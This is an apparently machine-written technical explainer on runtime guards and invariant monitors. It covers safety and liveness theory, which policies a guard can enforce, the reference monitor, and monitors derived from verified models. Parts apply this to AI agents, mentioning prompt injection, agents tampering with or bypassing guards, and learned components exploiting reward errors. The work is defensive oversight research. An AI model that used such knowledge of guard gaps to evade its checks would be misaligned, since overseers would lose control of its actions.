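# Runtime guards and invariant monitors for AI systems: enforcing verified properties and detecting departures from them

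## Why does a verified system still need checking while it runs?

Runtime guards and invariant monitors check a computer system while it runs. A monitor observes the system and reports whether it conforms to a specification, a precise statement of what the system may or must do. A guard is a monitor that checks each operation before it takes effect and can block or replace it. The idea goes back at least to the shared computers of the early 1970s, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions.

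Runtime guards and invariant monitors both address a limit of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system has some property. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal model, a mathematical description of the system. The deployed system can behave differently from that description.

### What a proof covers

The field still uses the definitions in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). An execution of a program is an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from a single action in the state before it. If the program halts, its last state is repeated forever. A property is the set of sequences that are acceptable, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in that set. A proof that it does covers all of those sequences, including the ones that testing misses because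 nobody thought to try them.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) reviews a proof that a ground rover will not collide with fixed or moving obstacles. The proof applies to a model of the rover and its surroundings, written in a logic that can handle both discrete decisions and continuous motion. A real rover on a particular slope may not match that model, so a method called ModelPlex checks at run time whether it does.

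Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) explains that such results also usually take the form "assuming Y, X is true". For example, a proof that binary search finds the right element assumes that the list is sorted. A proof may also depend on less visible assumptions, such as enough memory, a correct compiler, working hardware and an outside service that keeps its response format. Some of these conditions can change years after release, so a proof can stop applying even if nobody has changed the program.

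### Three gaps

The world can differ from the formal model used to verify a system. Luckcuck calls this the "reality gap" and describes an autonomous vehicle whose designers used an automatic tool to show, before deployment, that it always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. That result holds for the traffic in the model, but on a real road another car may turn up closer than the safe distance. A monitor therefore watches the surroundings and puts the vehicle into a safe-stop mode when they no longer match the model.

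The running software can also differ from the formal model, creating an implementation gap. HACL\* is a library of cryptographic code that Firefox and Linux use. Bhargavan (2026), who helped develop it, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the proofs cover about 245,000 lines of source code written in a verification language. A compiler turns this source into about 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and another 1,800 lines of C "stubs" connect the result to each platform. Users most often found bugs in the stubs, which nobody had verified, such as errors in handling byte order on machines that the project did not test.

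Finally, the specification can differ from what people wanted. Computer Things gives the example of a function called "inc". Its name suggests that it adds one to a number, but its specification says only that it takes an integer and returns an integer, so a version that subtracts one is provably correct. More proofs can't close this specification gap, because a proof takes the specification as given. Engineers treat the gap as a problem of validation (is this the right product?) rather than verification (does the product meet its specification?). It occurs in careful work too. The HACL\* developers twice found errors in the specifications they had verified their code against. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), written during a dispute with Bhargavan's company, reports three bugs, including a wrong specification, in the verified code of a younger library from that company, where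 Bhargavan had reported none.

Some failures fit more than one of these gaps. Well-known proofs of binary search used integers of unlimited size, but many programming languages use fixed-size integers, so adding two large numbers can overflow. Computer Things classifies this as a wrong property but acknowledges that it could also be called a broken assumption. For someone running the program, the label matters less than the divergence between what the system does and what its formal model or specification describes.

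### Traces, invariants, safety and liveness

A monitor or guard works from a trace, the recorded sequence of a system's actions and observations. At any moment the trace is finite and covers only the execution so far, so what a monitor can conclude from it depends on the kind of property being checked.

A safety property prohibits something, such as two processes writing to the same record at once. Alpern and Schneider's definition requires that every violation happen at an identifiable point and be irreversible. Formally, a set P of executions is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is some i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation, form an execution outside P.

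A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, such as the program terminating or every request getting an answer. No finite beginning of a run can show that the system has violated such a property, because however long a user has waited, the answer could still come. Formally, every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that α followed by β lies in P, the set of sequences that satisfy the property.

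Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program terminates with the right result" combines "it never terminates with a wrong result" (safety) and "it terminates" (liveness). "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, but adding a ten-second deadline makes it a safety property, because the trace shows a violation as soon as ten seconds pass without an answer.

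An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches, such as "the balance is never below zero". It is the simplest kind of safety property, because one can check it by looking at one state at a time. Proofs of safety properties in general rely on invariants. Such a proof shows that the condition holds at the start and that no single step can take the system from a state where it holds to one where it does not. A guard can use the same reasoning at run time. If the current state satisfies the invariant and the guard blocks any step that would break it, the next state satisfies it too.

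### Before deployment, during the run, and before the action

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) contains a rule that makes it easy to compare the ways of checking. To prevent leaks, a program must not send any message after it has read a file.

Verification before deployment examines the program's code, or a formal model of it, and tries to prove that no path leads from a read to a send. Schneider points out that if this succeeds for the program itself, the rule needs no run-time enforcement. But the attempt can fail because the number of states to examine can grow exponentially with the size of the system. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) presents run-time checking as a compromise for systems too large to verify in full.

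Runtime verification attaches a monitor to the running program. To check the rule that no message is sent after a read, the monitor only has to record whether a read has occurred. If a send follows, the monitor reports a violation, but the message may already have gone out. Some monitors then change the system to limit the damage or prevent a repeat, which Cassar classifies separately as runtime adaptation.

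Runtime enforcement applies the same test before each send operation. Once the program has read a file, a guard blocks the next send. The guards in Schneider's analysis terminate the program, while others suppress only that action or insert a different one. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a design for AI agents, notes that a guard that can only release or refuse an action can enforce only safety properties, because it has to decide based on the trace up to that point.

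Broadly, a proof covers every run of a formal model, while a run-time check covers one run of the actual system. The check uses memory and processor time on every run, and it can detect only what happens during that run. But Luckcuck observes that a monitor is usually simpler than the system it watches and can often reuse the specification that engineers wrote for the proof. Proofs and run-time checks work well together because a monitor can test the assumptions of an existing proof, and a guard can enforce a rule on a component that has no proof.

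### Checking the operation and not its author

AI agents contain a component of that second kind. A language model chooses the next step of a task and acts through tool calls, which are requests to run an external function such as sending an email or moving money. The model only produces the request, and ordinary software carries it out, so a guard can be placed between them.

Nobody can currently prove a large language model safe as a whole, or a typical learned controller such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Their behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data, not from explicit rules that a verifier could inspect. Luckcuck lists several ways learned components fail: they fit their training data too closely, meet cases the data did not contain, or exploit an error in the reward that trained them. The verification techniques he describes for neural networks deal with narrow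 questions, such as whether two inputs that look identical to a person can receive different labels. That survey is from 2021, but even better provers would need a precise specification to prove a language model safe, and nobody has one for "acts safely on any request in ordinary language".

Luckcuck advises pairing the learned component with a "governor" that keeps its output within a safe range, like the mechanical governor on an engine. The governor doesn't need an explanation of the output, because it checks the operation. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and guard for agents with a strong form of this aim, which is to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

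The running example is an agent that has to send Alice the public fields of a confidential report, once. The agent might instead try to send her the whole report. A bug in the surrounding code might have attached the wrong document, a web page might have contained a planted instruction (prompt injection), the language model might have produced the wrong call, or a person might have asked for the wrong thing. Whatever the cause, the guard looks up the classification of the message body, finds "Confidential" where the policy allows only "Public" to leave by email, and blocks the call. The agent can therefore stay outside the trusted base, which is the hardware and software that a guarantee assumes to be correct without proof.

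A guard can still check facts about a request and its data without judging the agent's motives. An ordinary access rule depends on which user a program is acting for. Many guards for agents also use provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from; in the report task, Alice's address has to come from a designated directory. *ConfGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that plan machinery maintenance, instead checks whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated mathematical model of the machine.

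### The reference monitor

The classic requirements for such a guard come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force. It dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run his own programs. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Despite its name, a reference monitor is a guard, because it decides before the access takes place.

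The study sets three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can disable it.
- It must always be invoked, with no way to bypass it. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it is always invoked.

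Anderson found that a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system handled input and output for the program with that check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

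The same requirements rule out the simplest way to restrain an AI agent, which is to write the rule into its prompt. The rule then reaches the language model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the data can override it however careful the wording or the training. The check must be outside the language model, and it must also cover every path to the action it restricts. Schneider's rule about sending works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves theorems about guarded agents that hold only if the deployed software satisfies seven assumptions. One is that the language model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the guard. Another is that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders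 does not count as a source of trusted input.

A guard has gaps of its own. Before anyone relied on one, Anderson asked for a proof that the formal model is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to it. In *Agenra*, a core with machine-checked proofs checks each call, but Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues still have to trust the compiler, the tools and the code that translates policies for the core. If an attacker corrupts the directory, the guard will correctly apply its rule to a wrong address.

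Missing rules are harder to notice. A policy that only restricts email to public data lets the agent send Alice unrelated public text instead of the report. Adding a rule that the message must come from the step that selects public fields stops this. But an attacker's document can also go through that step, and sending it uses up the one message the task allows. Another rule, about where that step's input came from, is needed to block the attacker's document.

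## Which rules can a guard enforce?

A rule can match its author's intent exactly and still be impossible for any guard to enforce. A guard must decide using only the trace so far and the proposed action, and it often can't reverse an action it has allowed. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out which rules a guard can enforce under these limits. The answer depends largely on whether the guard can block an action, delay it, or only observe it.

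### Guards that can only stop the program

Schneider showed that guards whose only response is to terminate the program can enforce only safety properties. His argument uses three facts about the guard's position.

First, the guard observes a single execution, so the policy must be a test that each execution passes or fails on its own. Rules about information flow don't have this form, because whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Second, the guard has no information about the future. If the next step would make the trace unacceptable, the guard has to stop the program, even if a later step would make the trace acceptable again, because the program might end before that later step. Third, the guard must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Together these conditions define a safety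 property.

When a guard cannot enforce a policy, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead. For example, the rule against sending messages after reading a file stops the program from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider notes that guards advertised as preventing information flow all enforce a stricter substitute of this kind. The strictest policy, which allows no execution, prevents every leak but also prevents the program from doing any useful work.

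Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata, abstract machines that change state in response to a program's actions. The automaton for the rule against sending after reading a file has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", where it has no transition for a send. The guard runs the automaton alongside the program and terminates the program when the automaton has no transition for the next action. Several guards used together enforce all their policies, so an author can divide a long policy into short ones.

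The converse of the theorem is false, because some safety properties can't be enforced. For example, a guard can't enforce the ten-second deadline for answering a request, because the clock keeps running after the guard stops the program. Schneider's example is a limit on how long a user can be denied a resource. A guard can't enforce this limit if it is measured in seconds, but it can if the limit is measured in execution steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

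### Guards that can hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) makes Schneider's result exact for guards that can only accept an action or halt the program. These guards can enforce a property if and only if it is a safety property, an algorithm can check it on finite traces, and a program that does nothing satisfies it.

*Edit Automata* (2003) describes a more powerful guard, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it again later. The program continues as if the action had taken effect, although nothing has happened in the outside world yet. Once the suppressed actions form an acceptable sequence, the guard releases them. Database transactions use the same idea, making changes visible only when the whole transaction is complete.

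With this power a guard can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A compliant execution therefore keeps reaching points where everything so far satisfies the property, and the guard can release what it is holding at each one. If an execution does not comply, there is a last such point, and the guard releases nothing after it.

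Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. One such liveness property requires any program that does anything to eventually write an audit record. A guard that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, because a program that has not yet written its record may still do so. An edit automaton enforces it by holding back every action until the program writes the record.

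A guard still cannot enforce some liveness properties. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open resource 1, open resource 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and so on forever. It eventually closes every resource, but at least one is always open after the first step, so the guard can never release anything. The rule is enforceable only if there is a single resource.

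In practice, a bigger limitation is that the guard has to be able to fake the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A guard can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide whether to send the message. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. Many tool calls by AI agents have the same problem, because the agent needs the real result to choose its next step.

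### Actions that a guard can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) deals with the problem of the clock by distinguishing controllable actions, which a guard can prevent, from actions it can only observe. A guard can only observe clock ticks, and most guards can only observe an administrator's changes to users' permissions.

A guard can enforce a rule that prohibits logins for three time units after a failure. It can't prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can count the ticks and block logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, nothing has violated the rule yet, so there is no reason for the guard to intervene. The fourth tick violates the rule, and the guard can't block a tick.

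This leads to a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Basin and colleagues proved that a guard can enforce a policy if and only if three things hold:

- Every violating execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an action the guard can only observe.
- An algorithm can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of some compliant execution.
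- The empty trace complies.

The result assumes that someone has classified the actions correctly. If an engineer lists an action as controllable but the guard cannot stop it, the proof does not apply.

Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, also ask whether the guard can add an action that the program did not request. This gives four kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Can the guard block it? | Can the guard add it? | Example |
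|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

The earlier results differ mainly in which rows they use. Schneider treats every action as suppressible, Ligatti and colleagues treat every action as controllable, and Basin and colleagues allow some actions to be suppressible and others only observable. An edit automaton must be able to insert later any action it holds back. Khoury and Hallé show that if every action is either suppressible or only observable, the guard cannot enforce a policy by holding actions back and inserting them later.

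### Agents with irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that send email and move money. The agent proposes one action at a time, and each action carries data such as a recipient and an amount. The guard allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. An allowed action takes effect immediately and irreversibly. If the guard blocks an action, the agent can propose something else.

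The guard bases its decision on the proposed action and on the committed trace, which contains only the actions that took effect. It can also use the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. Ray defines two requirements for the guard:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the committed trace never violates the policy.
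- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the guard lets every one of them through unchanged, at the step where the agent proposes it.

Ray's transparency is stricter than the version for edit automata because it applies "at the step". Ligatti and colleagues compare the program's whole sequence of actions with the guard's whole output, so a guard may delay actions as long as the two match in the end. In Ray's model, the two must match after every step, so a guard cannot delay any action.

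Ray's Theorem 1 applies to policies that at least one execution satisfies. Under the theorem, a deterministic guard can enforce such a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register automaton can recognise its good prefixes. Good prefixes are the finite traces that don't yet contain a violation. A register automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and extra memory, here for data values and counters. If the guard can be any program, the second condition is instead that some algorithm can tell good prefixes from bad ones.

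One direction of the proof constructs the guard. Suppose the policy is a safety property and an automaton recognises its good prefixes. The guard runs this automaton on the committed trace. When the agent proposes an action, the guard computes the state the automaton would enter next. If that state is bad, the guard blocks the action and leaves the automaton's state unchanged. Otherwise it allows the action and advances the automaton. This guard is sound because every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and the automaton never enters a bad state. It is transparent because a compliant sequence has only good prefixes, so the guard never blocks any of its actions.

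The other direction starts with a sound and transparent guard and shows that the policy must be a safety property. Suppose it isn't. Then some infinite sequence of actions, x, violates the policy even though every finite beginning of x has a compliant continuation. If the agent proposes the actions of x in order, then at each step the actions so far are also the beginning of some compliant sequence, and transparency requires the guard to allow them in that sequence. The guard has the same information in both cases, so it also allows them in x. The guard therefore allows all of x and is not sound, which contradicts the assumption.

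Finally, the guard itself is an automaton that recognises the good prefixes, where it accepts a finite trace if it allows every action in it. A good trace has a compliant continuation, so transparency requires the guard to allow every action. If the trace is bad, soundness requires the guard to refuse no later than the first violation, and transparency prevents it from refusing earlier.

Ray shows that a guard that makes random choices can still enforce only safety properties if soundness and transparency must hold with probability one. Letting the guard substitute actions doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies either, though it can make false blocks less harmful.

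### Payments and confirmations

The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is not a safety property. A payment without a confirmation does not yet violate the rule, because the confirmation may still come. By Theorem 1, no guard of the kind Ray describes can enforce it.

The guard has to decide whether to allow the first payment before the money moves. If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that may have been about to confirm, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the guard can't get the money back, so it is not sound. Replacing the payment with an equivalent one leaves the same choice, and replacing it with anything else changes a compliant sequence.

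An edit automaton avoids the choice by holding the payment until the agent confirms, then releasing the payment and the confirmation. Ray uses this case to show that a guard for irreversible actions can enforce strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton. In this version of the rule, one confirmation can settle all the payments before it. If each payment needed its own confirmation and the payments overlapped, the rule would resemble the one about opening and closing resources, and an edit automaton couldn't enforce it either. Holding the payment also doesn't work if the confirmation comes from a recipient who is waiting for the money.

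A designer can often replace such a rule with a safety property. For example, a guard can enforce "No payment without an earlier confirmation" by checking for the confirmation when the agent proposes the payment. Other replacements lose more of the original rule. Schneider discusses a seller who must provide a service after a customer pays. A guard can stop the seller from doing anything except providing that service, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing.

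### A daily cap on transfers

One of Ray's example policies limits the total that an agent can transfer to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is 100. The guard keeps a counter of the amount spent for each recipient and day, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a transfer, the guard adds the amount to the counter and allows the transfer if the sum is at most 100. The table shows what happens when the agent proposes transfers of 60, 30, 20 and 10 to the same recipient on the same day.

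| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Sum to check | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60 | Allow | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 90 | Allow | 90 |
| 20 | 90 | 110 | Block | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | Allow | 100 |

The counter stays at 90 after the third proposal because no money moved. The guard will allow up to 10 more to this recipient that day and block anything beyond that until the next day.

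A transparent guard must allow the last transfer, even though the four proposals together come to 120 and transparency protects only sequences that comply. The guard decides from the committed trace, which at that point contains 60 and 30. The trace would contain the same two transfers if the agent had never proposed the 20. In that case the sequence would be 60, 30, 10, which complies with the cap, so the guard would have to allow the 10. It must therefore allow the 10 in this case too.

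A guard that also kept a record of blocked proposals could refuse everything after the first attempt to exceed the cap and still satisfy the usual definitions of soundness and transparency. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that ordinary transparency does not limit what a guard does to a system that has violated the policy, and adds a stronger requirement, eventual transparency, to cover such systems. A bank might sensibly want a lockout after an attempted overspend, but the policy should then include it.

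The guard never has to reset a counter, because each combination of recipient and day has its own. It needs a trustworthy clock to date each transfer. It must also handle proposals one at a time, as the formal model does. If it checked two transfers of 60 at the same moment, both against a counter of zero, it would allow 120.

### Correct answers to every predicate

Theorem 1 assumes that the guard gets the right answer to every predicate. This is reasonable for the cap, which depends on an amount, a recipient and a date. It is also reasonable for another of Ray's examples, that the agent must send nothing after the user revokes its access, because the guard only has to remember whether the user has revoked it.

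Ray's remaining example, that the agent must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list, is harder. Checking the list is simple, but deciding whether a text contains personal information takes judgement. In practice, a classifier or language model makes that judgement, and it is sometimes wrong. If it misses a medical record in an attachment, the guard lets the email through even though it applies its rule correctly. The designer therefore has to trade missed violations against false blocks, and Theorem 1 does not describe that trade-off.

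The theorem also leaves out the consequences of a block, such as the delay, the agent's memory of the refusal and any new attempt. This doesn't affect soundness, because the guard checks each new attempt too, but it means we can't use the theorem to predict how much useful work a guarded agent will finish. Like Schneider's result, the theorem applies only if every action passes through the guard and the agent can't tamper with the guard, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

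### Checking a policy before using it

A rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake. For example, it may have a condition that no action can meet. Policy writers would like to find such rules beforehand, but Ray proves that whether a rule can ever block anything is undecidable if the policy language is rich enough: no algorithm can answer correctly for every policy. A language with two counters is rich enough if rules can increase them, decrease them and test whether they are zero.

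The proof uses the two-counter machine, a simple abstract computer. Its instructions can add one to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract one if it isn't. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt. Ray turns any two-counter machine into a policy with two actions, "tick" and "safe". Each tick makes the guard's automaton carry out one of the machine's instructions, and the instruction to halt corresponds to a violation. The policy can therefore block something if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that recognised useless rules could also decide whether any such machine halts.

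Although the analysis in advance is undecidable, an agent can always comply with the policy by choosing "safe", after which the policy allows everything. A guard can also enforce the policy by carrying out one instruction for each tick and blocking the tick that would halt the machine.

Ray also describes a more limited language in which the question is decidable. Its counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, only with a fixed number. Rules for individual recipients treat all recipients alike and can't make one recipient's limit depend on another's. The language can still express spending caps, rate limits, revocation of access and the requirement to log in before opening a file.

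Two simplifications make the analysis possible by leaving a finite number of situations to search. With a cap of 100, every total above 100 has the same effect, so the analysis can treat them all as 101 and consider only the values from 0 to 101. And because the recipients are independent and have the same rule, the cap can block a transfer to some recipient if and only if it can do so when there is only one recipient. The question is in the class PSPACE, which means that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, although the running time can grow exponentially. The analysis is done in advance, and at run time the guard only looks up one recipient's counter and does a small calculation.

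Some ordinary rules fall outside this language. A cap that subtracts refunds needs a counter that can go down. A rule that an agent may never spend more than it has received compares two counters, and Ray notes that such comparisons can have the same effect as counters that go down. An algorithm may still be able to analyse a particular rule of this kind, but Ray's result doesn't guarantee that one can.

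Basin and colleagues studied whether a guard can enforce a given policy when the guard can observe some actions but not prevent them. This problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete for policies written as finite-state automata. It is harder still for policies written in a temporal logic with deadlines, and undecidable for pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory. They also show how to construct a guard automatically from any enforceable finite-state policy.

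## How does a proof about a formal model become a check on the real system?

Basin and colleagues build their guards from policies with a finite number of states. A train or a robot has infinitely many states, because its position and speed vary continuously, and its safety depends on physics as well as software. Engineers who have proved such a machine safe can derive the run-time check from the formal model used in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer explain how in *ModelPlex* (2016), which expands a shorter paper from 2014. Their method produces a formula in ordinary arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate on each new set of measurements. It also produces a proof that any measurements satisfying the formula fit the model.

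### Which parts of a proved result to check

A safety result for a machine usually has the form A → [(ctrl; plant)\*] S. This means that if the starting condition A holds, the safety condition S holds however many times the controller (ctrl) and then the physical process (plant) run. Platzer's course slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, cover what can be wrong with each part and what a run-time check can do about it.

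| Part | What can be wrong | What a check can do |
|---|---|---|
| A, the starting condition | It does not hold, or it is so strict that nobody can turn the machine on | Keep the machine off if A fails |
| ctrl, the model of the controller | The real software makes decisions that the model rules out | Replace the decision |
| plant, the model of the physics | The real machine moves differently | Start the best available fallback |
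| S, the safety condition | It is the right answer to the wrong question | Very little, because the machine is already unsafe when S fails |

The last row rules out the most obvious monitor, one that only checks S. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay at least one foot from other cars. A collision may be unavoidable by the time the gap is less than a foot, so a useful monitor has to check the stopping distance, which depends on the car's speed. Checking the invariant from the proof also detects the problem too late, because the proof does not cover what the controller does once the invariant has failed.

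### The water tank

Mitsch and Platzer explain their method with a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is positive when water enters and negative when it leaves. The formal model is a hybrid program, a notation that combines program instructions with differential equations. Each round has four steps:

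1. `f := *` chooses any flow.
2. `?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)` discards the run unless the flow is within these limits.
3. `t := 0` resets a clock.
4. `{x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}` lets the level change at rate f while the clock runs. This can last for any length of time, provided that the level does not go below zero and the clock does not pass ε.

A star after the whole program means that it can repeat any number of times.

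The limit (m − x)/ε is the free space in the tank divided by the longest time until the next decision. Suppose the maximum level is 1, the current level is 0.5 and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The limit is then (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 per second, and inflow at that rate would fill the tank just as the controller runs again. At a level of 0.75 the limit falls to 0.125, and when the tank is full the controller can only hold the level or drain it.

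The program allows the controller to choose any permitted flow, so a proof about the program covers every controller that respects the limits, whether it fills the tank quickly or slowly.

Differential dynamic logic, the logic for hybrid programs, has two operators for describing what a program α can do. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. If "tank" stands for the repeated program, the safety result is:

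0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [tank] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)

The proof uses 0 ≤ x ≤ m as its invariant. In one round the level rises by at most ε × (m − x)/ε, which is m − x, so it can't pass m. Step 4 rules out a level below zero.

### Turning the model into arithmetic

At run time, the monitor has two successive sets of measurements. Let x, f and t be the earlier values and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ the later ones. The monitor has to determine whether the formal model could have made this transition. In the logic, the condition is:

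⟨tank⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The formula is true if at least one run of the program leads from the earlier values to the later ones. The method therefore needs both operators, one to prove that all of the model's behaviour is safe and the other to recognise behaviour that fits the model.

This condition is hard to evaluate directly, because it contains a loop, a free choice and a differential equation. Mitsch and Platzer give it to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, as if it were a theorem to prove. The proof can't be completed, since the condition is false for most pairs of measurements, but each step of the attempt replaces part of the program with something simpler:

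1. One round replaces the loop. If a single round can explain the change, so can the loop, so this makes the check stricter but never unsound.
2. The free choice becomes "there is a flow f", and the test becomes the condition −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. The solution of the differential equation replaces the equation. After T seconds the level is x + fT, so there must be a duration T that gives the later level, with the level at or above zero and the clock within ε throughout.
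4. The later measurements supply the unknown values. The flow must be f⁺ and the duration must be t⁺, so "there is" disappears.
5. Quantifier elimination, an algorithm for real arithmetic, removes "throughout". Here the level changes in a straight line, so it is enough to check both ends.

The part that the prover can't settle in advance is the monitor:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

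Suppose the level was 0.5 and the flow was 0.2 for 2 seconds. The model predicts a level of 0.9, so a reading of 0.9 passes. A reading of 1.0 fails, even though the tank has not overflowed, because the model doesn't account for the extra water.

Someone deriving this formula by hand could easily make a mistake. For example, the instruction `t := 0` suggests the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the clock runs afterwards. The prover avoids such errors and also does the slow computation before deployment. Deciding whether a formula of this kind is always true can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length.

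### Three monitors for each control cycle

The formula above is the model monitor. It runs at the start of each control cycle and compares the new measurements with the previous ones.

The controller monitor runs after the controller chooses a flow but before the valves move. It is derived in the same way, but without the differential equation, and its main condition for the tank is −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε. It is a guard because it can replace the controller's decision. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, it can prevent a command to the valves but can only observe the water.

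Mitsch and Platzer tested both monitors on a simulated tank with a maximum level of 1 and a control decision every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller requested an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor rejected it, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the simulation added an unexpected inflow of 1/20 per second. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the controller's request was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

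The fallback worked because the disturbance was small. A larger one could have made the tank overflow before the model monitor ran again. The prediction monitor addresses this by checking a decision against every motion that stays within a stated distance of the model until the next check. Suppose the real flow can differ from the requested flow by up to 0.05 per second. At a level of 0.5, the highest safe request is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. A request of 0.22 would pass the controller monitor but fail the prediction monitor.

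### What a passed check guarantees

The main theorem says that the system's latest measured state satisfies the safety condition if four things are true:

- Someone has proved the safety result for the formal model.
- The first measured state satisfies the starting condition.
- Every pair of successive states since then has passed the model monitor.
- Nothing else that matters to the model, the safety condition or the monitor has changed. The water temperature can vary, for example, but ε can't.

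Each passed check means that some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. These runs join into a single run from the first state to the latest one. The safety proof covers every run of the model, so it covers this one.

This theorem is about the present. It establishes that the tank's level is below m, which the reading already shows, and that the proof's invariant holds, which the theorems about the next interval require. If the invariant holds and a decision passes the controller monitor, the invariant will continue to hold for as long as the physics follows the model. If the decision passes the prediction monitor, the invariant will hold for the next ε seconds under any disturbance within the stated bound.

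Engineers have to justify that bound from their knowledge of the machine. Without such a bound, no monitor that takes measurements at intervals can guarantee safety, because anything could happen between two measurements. The next check must also come within ε seconds, and the measurements must be accurate to within the error the model includes.

The 2018 paper adds theorems about recovery after a failed check. The guard can recover from a bad decision by replacing it before it has any physical effect. When the physics departs from the model, the theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback starts at the same moment as the departure. However, a monitor doesn't detect the departure until the next measurement.

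### A false assumption about a bouncing ball

A failed check doesn't always mean danger. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) proves that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. In the formal model, the ball falls under gravity, and its velocity changes from v to −cv when it hits the floor, where c is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps, between 0 and 1. To simplify the proof, Platzer sets c to 1, so the ball loses no energy.

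The controller monitor derived from this model requires v⁺ = −v whenever the ball is on the floor, so a ball that lands at 4 metres per second must leave at the same speed. A real ball might leave at 3 metres per second, so the check fails at the first bounce. The model monitor fails too, because it requires the ball to conserve energy: 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where x is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

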